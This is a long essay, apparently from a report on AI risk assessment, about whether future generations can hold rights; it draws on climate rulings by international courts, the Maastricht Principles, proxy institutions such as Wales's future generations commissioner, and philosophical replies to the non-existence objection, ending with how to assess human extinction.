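The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about legal consequences for people "of the present and future generations" harmed by climate change, which gave the judges a good opportunity to settle whether future people hold rights. They replied that whether an individual can bring a claim against a state depends on the particular treaty, not on general rules of state responsibility. Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, finds that the court asked states to give "due regard" to the interests of future generations but never recognised that they hold rights. He worked for a campaign that submitted evidence to the court, and he clearly wanted a different answer, which makes his reading more credible on this point.

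Other campaigners are more positive. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *What the ICJ’s historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* (2025) argues that the court turned a moral idea into legal duties of prevention, due diligence and cooperation, and accepted fairness between generations as a principle for interpreting international law. Those duties help people born later, even if they are owed to other states. The opinion is not binding, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* points out, but national judges may well follow it.

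The Inter-American Court went further in its opinion on the climate emergency, recognising a right to a healthy climate and describing part of it as a collective interest shared by present and future generations. The opinion therefore treats future people as members of humanity as a whole, which is weaker than saying that each person born in 2100 already has an individual claim. The court also accepted that nature can hold rights.

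### Why climate rulings carry over to AI only in part

None of these courts had to decide whether climate change was real. The European Court of Human Rights relied heavily on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose findings neither Switzerland nor any other government in the case disputed. The International Court of Justice called the risk "indisputably established". There are expert reports on AI too, but governments have not agreed that it could cause extinction or lock-in, and a developer would contest that claim in court.

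The European Court divided causation into four questions, which show where an AI case would be harder to prove and where it might be easier.

| Question | Climate change | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the activity create the hazard? | Emissions warm the planet, and governments accept this | Experts disagree about whether and how a model could cause a catastrophe |
| Does the hazard harm people's rights? | Heatwaves already kill people | Extinction or lock-in plainly would, but neither has happened |
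| Are these claimants at particular risk? | Older women are, in heatwaves | Everybody may be at similar risk, so no group stands out |
| How much is this defendant responsible? | Each state causes a small share of emissions | One developer might be largely responsible, unless a customer or thief misused the model |

Causation may be easier to prove in a case about AI than in one about climate change. Many states contribute to warming, so the European Court of Human Rights did not require proof that the women suing Switzerland would have been safe if it alone had acted. An AI catastrophe might have a single main cause, although a developer could argue that a competitor would soon have released a similar model anyway.

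Probability is a bigger obstacle. The European Court requires evidence that a risk meets "a certain threshold", but the climate cases give little guidance on how to treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. Nuclear power may be a closer comparison. The German court cited its own 1978 decision on a fast-breeder reactor when it explained that the duty to protect life extends to the future. That decision did not require lawmakers to rule out every conceivable accident, so an AI developer could also cite it in its defence.

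Lawyers also distinguish preventing a known risk from taking precautions against an uncertain one. Judge Charlesworth drew this distinction in her separate opinion at the International Court of Justice, and Lalonde agrees with her that the court did not explain what precaution requires. The most serious AI hazards mostly fall under precaution, where the court's opinion gives the least guidance.

Even a claimant with good evidence has to decide what to challenge. Lalonde describes two climate cases brought by young Canadians. In one, they challenged a single oil pipeline, and the court found no evidence to support their claims. In the other, in which Lalonde was a plaintiff, they challenged the government's conduct as a whole, and a judge considered this too broad. Similarly, a court might find that a single AI model made little difference, while a challenge to a country's entire AI policy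 might look like an attempt to govern through the courts. *Intergenerational justice as a lever to impact climate policies* (2023) gives similar reasons why courts usually leave fairness between generations to legislatures: the standing of people who do not exist is abstract, and it is extremely difficult to prove that a policy failure endangered anyone.

An assessor can use some of the courts' reasoning without needing to win a lawsuit. Irreversible harm was a reason for the German judges to act early, and it is at least as good a reason with AI. The International Court of Justice also counted risk assessment among the things a careful state should do before harm occurs. Its opinion covers only the environment, but that idea does not depend on the harm being environmental.

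### Victims and remedies in the Maastricht Principles

The Maastricht Principles call for future generations to have more protection than most of these courts give them. Principle 22 calls for someone to represent future generations when a decision could affect their rights, and Principle 29 deals with the victims of violations. Because the Principles treat future people as rights-holders, someone can be a victim of a decision made before their birth. Under the German and European rulings, by contrast, a person born in 2100 would have no claim today, although she could bring one later if the harm continued in her lifetime.

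A remedy is harder to provide than a representative. A court usually orders a wrongdoer to restore what the victim lost, pay compensation, or stop. Nobody can compensate people who do not yet exist. A court could order a developer to pay into a fund, but the fund would have to last until 2100, and its managers could not know how much harm it would need to cover. If a locked-in regime controlled the courts, victims would have nowhere to bring a claim, and after human extinction there would be no claimants or judges.

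The remaining remedy is an order that stops the conduct in time. The Philippine children sought one when they asked for an end to logging licences. However, Lalonde notes that the International Court of Justice kept to the usual approach of acting only once at least part of the harm has occurred. For future generations, Principle 22 may therefore matter more than Principle 29, because a representative who takes part before a model's release might prevent a harm that no court could later repair.

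Living people also have to defend a favourable ruling, because unborn people cannot notice when a government stops complying. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany* reports that Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens have started a new case over changes to Germany's climate law, which they say disregard the 2021 order.

### Proxies an assessor could use

Wales has the best-known public office of this kind, an independent commissioner who acts as a guardian for future generations under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. The commissioner encourages public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do, and can review their conduct and make recommendations, but cannot overrule them. If a Welsh council wanted to buy an AI hiring tool, the commissioner could ask how it would affect people in thirty years. Companies that release frontier models are outside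 the commissioner's remit, though their risk assessors could still ask the commissioner for an opinion.

Offices that speak for future generations depend on the governments they criticise. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. Hungary set up a separate ombudsman in 2008 and downgraded the post to a deputy ombudsman a few years later. A proxy appointed and paid by an AI company could be even easier to remove, so the company would have to protect the proxy's position in advance, for example with a fixed term and a right to publish objections.

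Assessors have less to draw on internationally. The UN Secretary-General proposed a special envoy for future generations in 2021, but the post was still unfilled when SOIF reviewed the Declaration's first year. In the European Union, Glenn Micallef became the first commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness in December 2024. His portfolio also includes youth, culture and sport, and much of the EU's work on intergenerational fairness concerns young and old people who are already alive. An assessor could consult either office about principles, but neither was meant to review individual AI models.

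A developer could easily organise a youth panel by recruiting twenty teenagers, explaining the model to them and asking what worries them. Their answers would be valuable, partly because they may live with the consequences until 2090. But they would be speaking for themselves, and might accept a benefit that harms people born after 2100. An assessor who wants the panel's views on future generations has to ask for them explicitly, and should record them separately from what the teenagers want for themselves.

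### Asking people to play future residents

Another method is to ask some participants to argue as if they lived in the future. Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and Saijo tested this in *Negotiating with the future* (2017), a laboratory experiment in Japan. Groups of three chose between two sums of money. The larger sum reduced what later groups could earn, and the smaller one did not. In some groups, one member had the task of negotiating on behalf of the next generation. Of these groups, 60% chose the smaller sum, compared with 28% of groups without such a member.

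That is a large difference for such an easy change. A developer could copy it by asking one of the people who decide on a release to argue as a resident of 2100. But the experiment does not show that this would work in a company. The participants gave up only small amounts of money, they knew exactly how their choice would affect the next group, and nobody's career depended on the result. A manager who wants to release a model before a competitor has much more to lose.

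A later experiment, reported in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021), used a similar method with individuals. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo asked each person to imagine being in the next generation and state what they would want from the current one, then to make the real choice from their own position. This made people less likely to choose the unsustainable option when earlier generations had already put sustainability at risk. The finding supports the general idea, but it is not a direct replication of the 2017 result, and Saijo worked on both experiments.

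### Whether a proxy can represent people who cannot choose one

People not yet born cannot choose a proxy such as the Welsh commissioner, or dismiss one who represents them badly. Elected politicians have to face voters, and the European Court expected an association to be genuinely representative, but a proxy for the unborn has no members to consult. The proxy might present their own political opinions as the wishes of future people, who cannot contradict them.

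The proxy also has to guess what those people will want. Someone in 1900 trying to speak for people today might have asked for more horses and stricter rules on modesty. People in 2100 may value privacy much less than people do now, or may want to share their lives with AI systems in ways that would seem strange today. A proxy who tried to preserve current tastes for them could harm them.

The usual reply is that a proxy needs to defend only future people's basic interests, which does not require knowing their tastes. People in 2100 will almost certainly need food, health and physical safety, and they will be better off if they can change their government and institutions. Being able to change institutions removes much of the worry about unknown preferences, because future people could then correct a proxy's wrong guess. Defending only basic interests also makes the lack of authorisation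 less serious, just as a passer-by does not need permission to represent a stranger's child before pulling the child out of a river.

Basic interests do not settle every question, however. Suppose a model could speed up the search for cancer treatments but also carries a small risk of helping somebody build a biological weapon. Future people have a basic interest in both health and safety, so one proxy might ask for a quick release and another for a delay, and both could claim to speak for the same people.

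## Answering the objection that people who do not exist cannot hold rights

A proxy can defend the interests of people born in 2100 whether or not those people have rights. But an assessor who wants to record them as rights-holders has to answer the non-existence objection, which holds that someone who does not exist cannot now have a right. The philosophers Richard De George and Ruth Macklin made this argument around 1980, and Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek defended it in *Justice, Posterity, and the Environment* (2001). *Climate Change and Intergenerational Justice* (2008) summarizes the objection as the claim that people who do not yet exist "cannot have anything, including rights".

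### The argument step by step

The objection has five steps:

1. A right needs a holder.
2. Future people do not exist.
3. So future people hold no rights now.
4. If somebody owes a duty to a person, that person has a matching right.
5. So nobody now owes a duty to future people.

Lawyers call the idea in step 4 correlativity. If a shop owes a customer a refund, the customer has a right to it, and it would be odd to have the duty or the right without the other. But step 5 follows only if the duty and the right must exist at the same time. Step 4 does not include that condition, which is much less obvious than the rest of the argument.

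Beckerman and Pasek accept that living people have moral obligations concerning those who come later, and deny only that future people have corresponding rights.

Suppose that in 2026 a company uses an AI model to rewrite the software that controls the gates of a dam. The new program stores dates in a format that runs out in 2066, which will cause the gates to open. An engineer notices the flaw, but the company leaves it in because fixing it would delay the launch. In 2066 the flood injures Ana, who is 20. Most people would say that the company wronged her. According to the objection, the company owed her nothing in 2026 because she did not exist, and by 2066 its careless work was forty years in the past.

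### Unknown individuals are a separate problem

People sometimes confuse the objection with a weaker complaint, that nobody can say who future people will be. An assessor can answer that complaint by naming a class of people, in this case the residents downstream, just as an assessor can refer to next month's job applicants without knowing who they will be.

Pinto e Netto (2026), a constitutional lawyer, makes a more serious version of the objection in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations’ “Rights”*. She points out that a judge who balances one right against another needs to know what each contains and how much it weighs. Nobody knows whether future people will be rich or poor, what they will consider a dignified life, or what political system they will want. She also doubts that they form one group, and asks how much the unborn children of Sweden have in common with those of Guinea.

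How much this matters depends on which right is at stake. *On Future Generations' Future Rights* (Gosseries, 2008) notes that the number of future people is unknown, so a right to a fixed share of some resource would have to allow for changes in population. Ana's right to physical safety does not depend on how many other people are alive in 2066 or on her idea of a good life.

### The will theory and the interest theory

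Whether someone can hold a right before birth depends partly on what rights are for, and philosophers have two main theories about this.

On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. A customer who is owed a refund, for example, can demand it, sue for it, or waive it. People not yet born can do none of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent imbalance of power between the living and those who come later. Hillel Steiner, a leading will theorist, concludes that future people have no rights against people alive today.

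The theory also has trouble with babies, who cannot waive or enforce anything, and many philosophers reject it for that reason. Its defenders can reply that a guardian makes the choices for the baby. That reply is harder to extend to a proxy for the unborn, such as the Welsh commissioner, because a guardian acts for a child who already exists and can later hold the guardian to account. A proxy for people born in 2180 will be long dead by then.

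On the interest theory, a right protects an interest important enough to put somebody else under a duty. The holder does not have to be able to choose, so babies and people in a coma have rights. Joel Feinberg applied this approach to future people in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). He argued that although we do not know who they will be, we know they will have interests that we can affect now.

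| Person | Will theory | Interest theory |
|---|---|---|
| An adult job applicant in 2026 | Holds rights | Holds rights |
| A baby in 2026 | Holds rights only if a guardian's choices count as the baby's | Holds rights |
| Ana in 2026, twenty years before her birth | Holds no rights | Will have interests that people can already damage |
| Ana in 2066 | Holds rights, and can sue the company or drop the claim | Holds rights |

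Even on the will theory, Ana has rights as an adult. She can give up compensation in 2066, but she cannot release the company from a duty to write safe software in 2026, because the company had to perform that duty before she was born.

The interest theory does not defeat the objection by itself. It does not require right-holders to be able to make choices, but someone who does not exist has no interests yet either. A defender of future people's rights still has to explain how an interest that begins in 2046 can create a duty in 2026.

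### Future people will have rights when they exist

Robert Elliot set out two replies in *The Rights of Future People* (1989). The bolder one is that a right can exist before its holder does. Some philosophers support this with eternalism, the view that past, present and future things are all equally real. If that is correct, step 2 is false in the sense that matters, because Ana is real but lives at a later time. A drawback of this defence is that it makes judgments about a dam's safety depend on the metaphysics of time.

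In a more modest reply, Elliot concedes that future people hold no rights now, but argues that they will hold rights once they exist and that present actions can violate those later rights. He accepts the first three steps and denies that a duty and its matching right must exist at the same time. Gosseries takes a similar position.

Henry Shue (2015), in *Last Opportunities*, argues with an ordinary example that we can have duties to people who do not yet exist. Suppose he will have a daughter a year from now, and it would take him 25 years to save for her education. If she goes to university at about 21, he has to start saving before she is born. If he waits until she applies, it will be too late to do what he owes her. Shue thinks duties can also outlive the person they concern. He still considers himself bound by the promises he made to his father, who died more than fifty years before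 Shue wrote the article.

Shue describes his duties to save for a daughter as duties towards any daughter he later turns out to have. This allows for the possibility that he never has one, in which case nobody can complain that he did not save. One could object that saving is merely sensible until she is born, and that he owes it to nobody. But if she does arrive, telling her that he owed her nothing during the years when saving was possible would be a poor excuse.

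Herrler (2022), in *Human rights and climate risks for future generations*, calls such duties "obligations with advance effect". He quotes the philosopher Derek Bell, who argues that all duties based on human rights work this way, because an action always comes before its effects. But when a driver has to brake to avoid hitting a pedestrian, the pedestrian already exists and has rights. Bell's argument therefore shows that a duty can come before the harm, while Shue's example is better evidence that it can also come before the person.

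According to Herrler, these obligations depend on three assumptions: people with human rights will live in the future, present actions can affect those rights, and this applies especially to rights to basic needs that change little over time. All three hold in the dam example, because people will almost certainly live downstream in 2066, the flaw can injure them, and they will still need protection from drowning. Herrler sees similar reasoning in the German climate order, although the court denied that unborn people have fundamental rights.

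On this reply, the company acts wrongly in 2026 and violates Ana's right in 2066. The gap is not strange, since somebody who posts a letter bomb on Monday wrongs the person who opens it on Thursday, and a longer delay would not make the bomb more acceptable. If another engineer repairs the software in 2050, the company violates nobody's right, although it still took a risk it should not have taken. The assessor works before anyone knows whether the software will be repaired, and so has to record the right as one the flaw puts at risk.

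Beckerman and Pasek, like De George, also argue that nobody can have a right to something that no longer exists in their lifetime. For example, a person born in 2100 could not have a right to see an animal that died out in 2050. Awkwardly, this implies that destroying a thing completely is less of a wrong than damaging it. The argument also does not apply to Ana, whose body and health will exist in 2066. The non-identity problem, which arises when the harmful decision itself affects who is born, matters more for lock-in.

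### Generations as groups

Another reply is that each generation holds rights as a group, as the American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss argued in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). On her account, these rights do not depend on how many members a generation has or who they are. Each generation receives the Earth's natural and cultural legacy in trust and has to preserve it for those who follow. The legal scholar Paul Barresi objected that the theory should focus on individual rights to fit Western legal traditions. Brown Weiss answered in *A Reply to Barresi’s “Beyond Fairness to Future Generations”* that her principle already resonated with legal traditions around the world, including Western ones. This is evidence of its appeal, but it does not show who holds the rights today.

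Assigning rights to a generation as a group is a good answer to the objection that we do not know who its members will be. It is a weaker answer to the objection that future people do not exist, because the generation born in 2100 does not exist today either.

The reply works better for a group that already exists and will continue, such as a people or a town. Cynthia Houniuhi told the International Court of Justice in December 2024 that land is a place where "generations past, present and future converge". Basson and colleagues similarly see humanity as an "unbroken continuum". On this view, a people that exists today can hold a right that its later members will share. But Pinto e Netto warns that lawyers may misrepresent Indigenous traditions if they use them to create a separate class of future rights-holders, because many of those traditions treat past, present and future members as one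 community.

In the dam example, the town downstream exists in both 2026 and 2066, so the company can owe it a duty throughout. That is a good reason to repair the software, but it does not fully explain Ana's grievance, because the injury is hers, not the town's, and she might have moved there only a month before the flood.

### Duties without matching rights

One can also reject step 4. A company may have a duty to test its software without owing that duty to any particular person. Someone who gives this reply does not have to explain how an unborn person can hold a right.

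Pinto e Netto prefers this approach. She cites a survey by Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler, who found that many constitutions mention future generations, but usually by placing a duty on the state. She also thinks that other scholars read rights for future generations into judgments that do not contain them. Her example is the *Urgenda* case, in which the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. The court relied on the danger to "the current generation of citizens", though some writers describe the case as a victory for the rights of future people.

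International law may contain a similar duty. The University of Auckland's *Due Regard for Future Generations* describes the work of law professor Caroline Foster, who asks whether states already have to give future generations "due regard", even if lawyers have not fully recognised the requirement. The International Court of Justice used the same phrase in its climate opinion. Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, worries that this could become box-ticking, with states declaring that they have considered future generations and then changing nothing. An AI company could do the same with one sentence in a risk assessment.

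Giving up rights has another drawback. If the company owed its duty to nobody, it behaved badly in 2026 but did not wrong Ana, the person in hospital, and that seems to miss something. But a duty without a right may be enough for an assessor who only has to decide whether the company should repair the flaw.

### Reading existing human rights texts to include future people

These replies concern what rights future people could have in principle, but there is also the question of whether existing law recognises them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights sets no time limit, but its first article states that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights". Herrler acknowledges that this wording appears to cover only people who already exist. "Born" could also be read to mean that each person's rights begin at birth, whatever the year. That reading fits Elliot's modest reply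 well, because everyone born in 2046 will have human rights from birth.

*The Rights of (Future) Humans Qua Humans* starts from the common idea that people have human rights simply because they are human. If so, when people are born should not affect whether they have those rights.

Behrendt (2024), in *Facing the Future*, addresses the legal argument to legal positivists, who think that a moral duty, however compelling, is not law unless the legal system has in some way adopted it. Behrendt replies that legislatures have already done what is needed. When a legal order gives every human being a right to health, it makes all holders of that right equal in rank, so each can demand that the others respect it. People born later will also be human beings, so she concludes that their health creates obligations now.

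Behrendt's theory of interpretation weakens this conclusion. She believes that readers create the meaning of a legal text and that no reading is correct by default. If so, a judge who takes "everyone" to mean everyone now alive has not misread the text, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled similarly. Behrendt makes a good case that judges can read human rights texts to include future people, but not that they must.

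The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has been more receptive. Lawrence reports that its 2025 opinion found "an emerging trend towards recognising future generations as rights holders" and cited the Maastricht Principles, so these principles, written by experts, now have some judicial support. But the trend has not yet become a legal rule, and the court left it unclear whether anyone could bring it a claim on behalf of future generations.

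The same uncertainty affects proposals for AI safety. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose AI systems that predict when a plan would violate someone's negative rights (rights against harmful interference) and reject the plan. Because they begin with rights that already have wide international support, they leave future generations out of the present framework, although they do not want to exclude them permanently. An AI system built on this basis might protect everyone living below the dam in 2026 but not Ana.

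### Stephen Humphreys's case against "future generations"

*Against future generations* (Humphreys, 2022) raises a different objection, which would remain even if everyone agreed that future people can hold rights. Humphreys argues that talk of future generations blurs important boundaries and lets governments avoid urgent responsibilities to people alive today while appearing to accept responsibility for an abstract future. For example, a rich country could promise to protect the people of 2100 while refusing to help a poorer country with this year's floods. Similarly, an AI company could advertise its concern about human extinction while its hiring tool discriminates against applicants today.

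Other critics agree that the phrase "future generations" can hide inequality. Jones (2025), in *No Future for Future Generations*, argues that international environmental law's conception of the future generations it protects includes only some humans. Pinto e Netto adds that even if the law gave every future person the same rights, many would still be too poor to use them.

Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla (2023), in *In Defence of Future Generations*, reply that Humphreys takes too narrow a view of the debate. They draw on Indigenous law and environmental cases, many from poorer countries, where courts have used the idea of future generations to demand more from present governments. They think the idea has "emancipatory power", as long as lawyers keep working with the communities most exposed to harm. Wewerinke-Singh helped draft the Maastricht Principles, so she is partly defending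 her own work. Pinto e Netto values their contribution but finds that the sources they cite use "future generations" in several senses.

Peter Lawrence also replied to Humphreys, in *International Law Must Respond to the Reality of Future Generations* (2023), and Humphreys answered his critics in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023). In his 2026 article, Lawrence argues that the law must be fair both within and between generations. A government that considers only the living can put off difficult emission cuts and leave the burden to people who have no say. Lawrence points out that the Inter-American Court wanted states to avoid disproportionate burdens on both present and future generations, which suggests that judges can consider both.

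The Maastricht Principles address part of Humphreys's concern. Under Principle 7(c), restrictions that protect future generations must not take away the human rights of living people or place disproportionate burdens on disadvantaged groups. The text forbids the trade-off he fears, although a government could still quote it selectively.

Humphreys gives assessors a good reason to record harm to living people fully and separately, so that concern for people in 2100 does not obscure it, but no reason to leave Ana out. Many children alive in 2026 will still live below the dam in 2066, and repairing the software protects them too. The conflict he describes arises mainly when money or attention spent on one group cannot be spent on the other.

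### The reply an assessor can rely on

The best reply for an assessor to use is Elliot's modest one, that future people will have rights when they exist and that present acts can violate those rights. It does not require anyone to hold a right before birth, and it explains why Ana has a grievance of her own. For the dam, the assessor could write: "People living downstream in 2066 will have a right to physical safety, and this flaw could violate it." The assessor should present this as a moral claim, not as settled law. If a company's lawyers reject it, the assessor can fall back on duties without matching rights, which still give the company a reason to repair the software.

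The reply holds only if the people come to exist. Gosseries insists on this condition and adds that future people cannot have a right to existence itself. The dam example easily meets the condition. If Ana's parents never meet, the company cannot violate any right of hers, but the flood will injure somebody else who has the same right. The condition would fail if an AI system caused human extinction before 2066, because there would be nobody downstream whose rights the flaw could violate.

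## Assessing extinction, after which no future people exist

If an AI system ended the human species in 2036, Ana would never be born, so the reply based on her future rights would not apply to her. Yet most people would think extinction far worse than the flood from the dam. An assessor therefore has to work out which people extinction can wrong, and whether anything else about it counts as a loss.

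### What "will exist" leaves out

Liebenberg and colleagues' definition of future generations covers only people who "will exist". It includes billions of people born after 2036 if humanity survives, but none of them if humanity dies out that year. In that case, the catastrophe cannot violate their rights under the Principles. An assessor in 2026 doesn't know which will happen, so they can't say whether the definition includes Ana.

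The United Nations Declaration on Future Generations also leaves out the case where no future people exist. It describes generations "who will inherit this planet", but after extinction nobody would inherit it. This omission hardly matters for pollution or climate change, because people will almost certainly be alive in 2100 to be affected.

The Maastricht Principles reflect concern about catastrophes on this scale. The strong precaution in Principle 9 protects both the Earth's ability to sustain human life and humankind's "common biological and cultural heritage". If somebody used an AI model to design a virus that killed everyone, the Earth could still sustain human life, so the phrase about heritage fits this case better. However, Principle 9 begins with possible violations of the human rights of future generations, so a strict reader would return to the question of who "will exist".

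### Does Principle 4(c) settle the matter?

Liebenberg and colleagues state in Principle 4(c) that nothing in the text recognises a right of human embryos or fetuses to be born, or obliges anyone to give birth. They also rule out using the Principles to interfere with decisions about pregnancy or abortion. Without this clause, opponents of abortion could cite the rights of future generations against women who seek abortions.

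The wording of the clause does not cover Ana, because someone who was never conceived is not an embryo or a fetus. But in the commentary, Basson and colleagues write that nobody has a right under international law to be born in the future, and that the Principles concern people who will exist, not people who ought to exist. On their reading, Ana has no right to be born, whether her parents decide against having children or a catastrophe kills them first.

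Some scholars argue that potential people have no right to be born because nobody has to have children. This argument works better for families than for catastrophes, because having no duty to create a person does not make it permissible to prevent their birth by any means. Before Ana is conceived, her parents may choose to stay childless, but a chemical company that secretly made them infertile would do something seriously wrong. The company would wrong the parents, because the decision was theirs, so the example does not show that Ana has a right to be born.

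Basson and colleagues also mention genocide. National, ethnic, racial and religious groups have a collective right to be free from deliberate attempts to destroy them by preventing births. This right belongs to a group that already exists, so it does not require unborn people to have rights. The 1948 Genocide Convention protects these particular groups, not humanity as a whole, and requires an intent to destroy them. A developer who carelessly released a dangerous model would have no such intent. Still, under genocide law, preventing births can be a wrong even if the people never born have no rights.

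Principle 4(c), read with the commentary, establishes that people who are never conceived are not rights-holders under the Maastricht Principles, but it leaves open whether causing extinction is wrong for other reasons. A developer could not use the clause as a defence, because a duty not to kill everybody does not require any woman to have a child.

### Four groups of people

Extinction affects people differently depending on when, or whether, they live.

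| Group | What happens to them | Can somebody wrong them? |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today who live until the event | It kills them | Yes, they hold rights now |
| People born between today and the event | It kills them, many as children | Yes, they will hold rights from birth |
| Survivors of a collapse that almost ends the species, and their descendants | They live in much worse conditions, and may die out later | Yes, though the descendants raise a further difficulty |
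| People never born because of the event | They never exist | Not as individuals |

Assessors can easily overlook people born between the assessment and the extinction. The UN estimates that there will be more than 10 billion births before 2100, or about 130 million a year. If extinction came ten years after the assessment, about 1.3 billion people would have been born in between. At present rates, roughly 4% of them would die in early childhood from other causes. The event would kill the remaining 1.25 billion or so, all aged ten or younger. The world population would be about 9 billion by then, so around one victim in seven would be a child born after the assessment.

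If Mira is born in 2030, she will have a right to life from birth, and an extinction in 2036 would kill her at age six. Her claim is as good as Ana's against the dam company, and it does not depend on any view about people who never exist. An assessor who excludes future generations because extinction prevents their existence would therefore leave out more than a billion children whom it kills. This number grows the longer extinction is delayed, to about 2.6 billion births if it comes after twenty years.

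Survivors matter because a catastrophe can be enormous without ending the species. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes biological extinction from the permanent loss of civilisation and from irreversible disempowerment, in which people live on without meaningful control over their future. Recovery may remain possible even after a severe catastrophe. Survivors' grandchildren might grow up without medicine or reliable food, and they could reasonably blame whoever caused the collapse. However, the collapse would also have influenced which grandchildren were born, which raises the non-identity problem, as lock-in does.

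### The puzzle of risk

Extinction risks have an odd structure. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2026 that has a 1% chance of causing extinction in 2036. Ana's mother is ten years old when it is released.

| Person | If humanity survives | If extinction happens in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's mother, born in 2016 | She lives on | It kills her at 20 |
| Mira, born in 2030 | She lives on | It kills her at six |
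| Ana, born in 2046 if at all | She is born, and the gamble has not hurt her | She never exists |

The gamble could turn out terribly for Ana's mother and for Mira, but there is no outcome in which Ana exists and the gamble has harmed her. This is true whether the chance of extinction is one in a hundred or one in two. It seems to follow that the developer can take any risk with humanity's survival without wronging anybody born after 2036.

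Exposing people to a risk may wrong them even if nothing happens. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argued in *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009) that a person who imposes a risk takes safe options away from others. Somebody who unknowingly walks across a minefield has lost the option of a safe walk, even if she reaches the other side. On this view, Ana's mother has a complaint in 2037, even though the danger has passed. Ana does not, because she is born after the gamble is over and it has removed none of her options.

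The puzzle gets worse if the model also has benefits, such as speeding up the search for cancer treatments. Everyone born after 2036 will live in a world where extinction did not happen, and many of them will receive those treatments. If an assessor records only effects on people who will exist, the entry for generations after 2036 will contain benefits and no extinction harm, however likely extinction was. Adding those generations to the assessment would then make the release look better. The score would be misleading because, for those generations, the method leaves out extinction, the main thing that could go wrong.

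The Maastricht Principles do not solve this problem, because the threshold in Principle 16 is a substantial risk of rights violations. A collapse with survivors plainly carries such a risk. Extinction carries it for children alive at the time, but not for people who would have been born later. An assessor therefore needs grounds other than the rights of those unborn people to explain why the end of humanity matters beyond the deaths it causes.

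### The right to life of the people whom extinction would kill

The simplest objection to extinction is that it would kill everyone alive. Basson and colleagues point out that states may not suspend the right to life, even in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A government therefore could not suspend that right by declaring an AI race with a rival to be an emergency.

This does not rule out every risk. Governments allow cars and aeroplanes, which kill people every year, so an assessor still has to argue that a particular chance of extinction is too high. That should not be difficult for the gamble in the example, because few regulators would approve an aircraft with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing all its passengers, and the people put at risk by the gamble include some who never agreed to it.

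The right to life is less useful for explaining why extinction would be bad if the extinction is slow. For example, AI companions could become so attractive that people gradually stop having children, and the last human dies of old age in 2150. If everyone chose this freely, nobody would have killed anyone or violated anyone's right to life. An assessor who thinks this outcome would still be terrible needs another reason for thinking so.

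### Humankind in UNESCO's 1997 declaration

In November 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. In Article 3, they agreed that present generations should strive to maintain and perpetuate humankind, with due respect for human dignity. In a set of common principles for its agencies, the UN counts the declaration as part of its long history of recognising the importance of future generations.

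Article 3 avoids the gap in the Maastricht definition because it concerns humankind, which exists today. An assessor can see that extinction would defeat the article's purpose without identifying anyone who would have lived after 2036. The article's reference to dignity also matters because it weighs against any attempt by governments to perpetuate humankind by forcing women to have children. Read this way, Article 3 is compatible with Principle 4(c).

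The declaration has limits as an authority on AI. It is soft law, and "should strive" is a modest demand. Article 3 also forbids undermining the nature and form of human life, which suggests that governments were thinking about genetics. They adopted the declaration in the year that scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and the same conference approved a declaration on the human genome. Still, it is a better source on the loss of humanity's future than the Maastricht Principles, though it does not explain why humankind should continue.

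### Happy lives and miserable lives

Philosophers disagree about whether preventing a happy life is bad at all. If a couple know that any child they conceived now would live for two years in constant pain, most people think the couple have a strong reason to wait or not to have a child. If the child would be happy, most people think the couple may have it but have no duty to. Philosophers call this difference the asymmetry. Jan Narveson, whom Basson and colleagues cite against a right to be born, gave an early account of it in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967).

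The asymmetry fits ordinary views about having children, but on its own it has the strange implication that extinction would be an improvement, apart from the harm to people already alive. If humanity continues, most future people may be glad to be alive, while some will have miserable lives. Under the asymmetry, we have no reason to create the happy people for their own sake, but we do have a reason to avoid creating the miserable ones. Extinction would prevent both, and an assessor applying only the asymmetry would count just the prevented misery.

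Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject the asymmetry. A total view judges an outcome by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so every happy life makes the world better. Extinction is then an immense loss, and its size depends on how many people would have lived. But the total view also implies that a couple has some reason to have a happy child because the child's well-being would add to the total, and that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one. Many people find that at least as hard to believe as what the asymmetry implies about extinction.

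In *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), Johann Frick tries to keep the asymmetry without the strange result by comparing having a child to making a promise. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. You also have a reason not to make a promise you know you will break. In the same way, parents have a reason to make life go well for any child they have, and a reason not to create a child whose life is bound to go badly, but neither gives them a reason to have a happy child.

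The comparison explains why a couple may stay childless, but Frick needs a separate argument for why humanity should continue.

### Reasons that nobody is owed

Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable for its own sake, beyond the value of each person's life, and that the right response to something valuable is often to preserve it. People who want to save the tiger usually think the world should go on having tigers, and are not thinking of individual tigers that might otherwise never be born. On Frick's view, we have a similar reason to keep humanity going, which is not a reason to make the population as large as possible.

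Basson and colleagues discuss an Ecuadorian case about damage to the Vilcabamba River and find that the court implicitly endorsed duties of trusteeship that forbid people to cause the extinction of species. If people can have a duty not to wipe out a species of frog without owing anything to unborn frogs, they could also have a duty not to wipe out humans that is not owed to unborn people. This is only an analogy, because the case concerned a road and a river.

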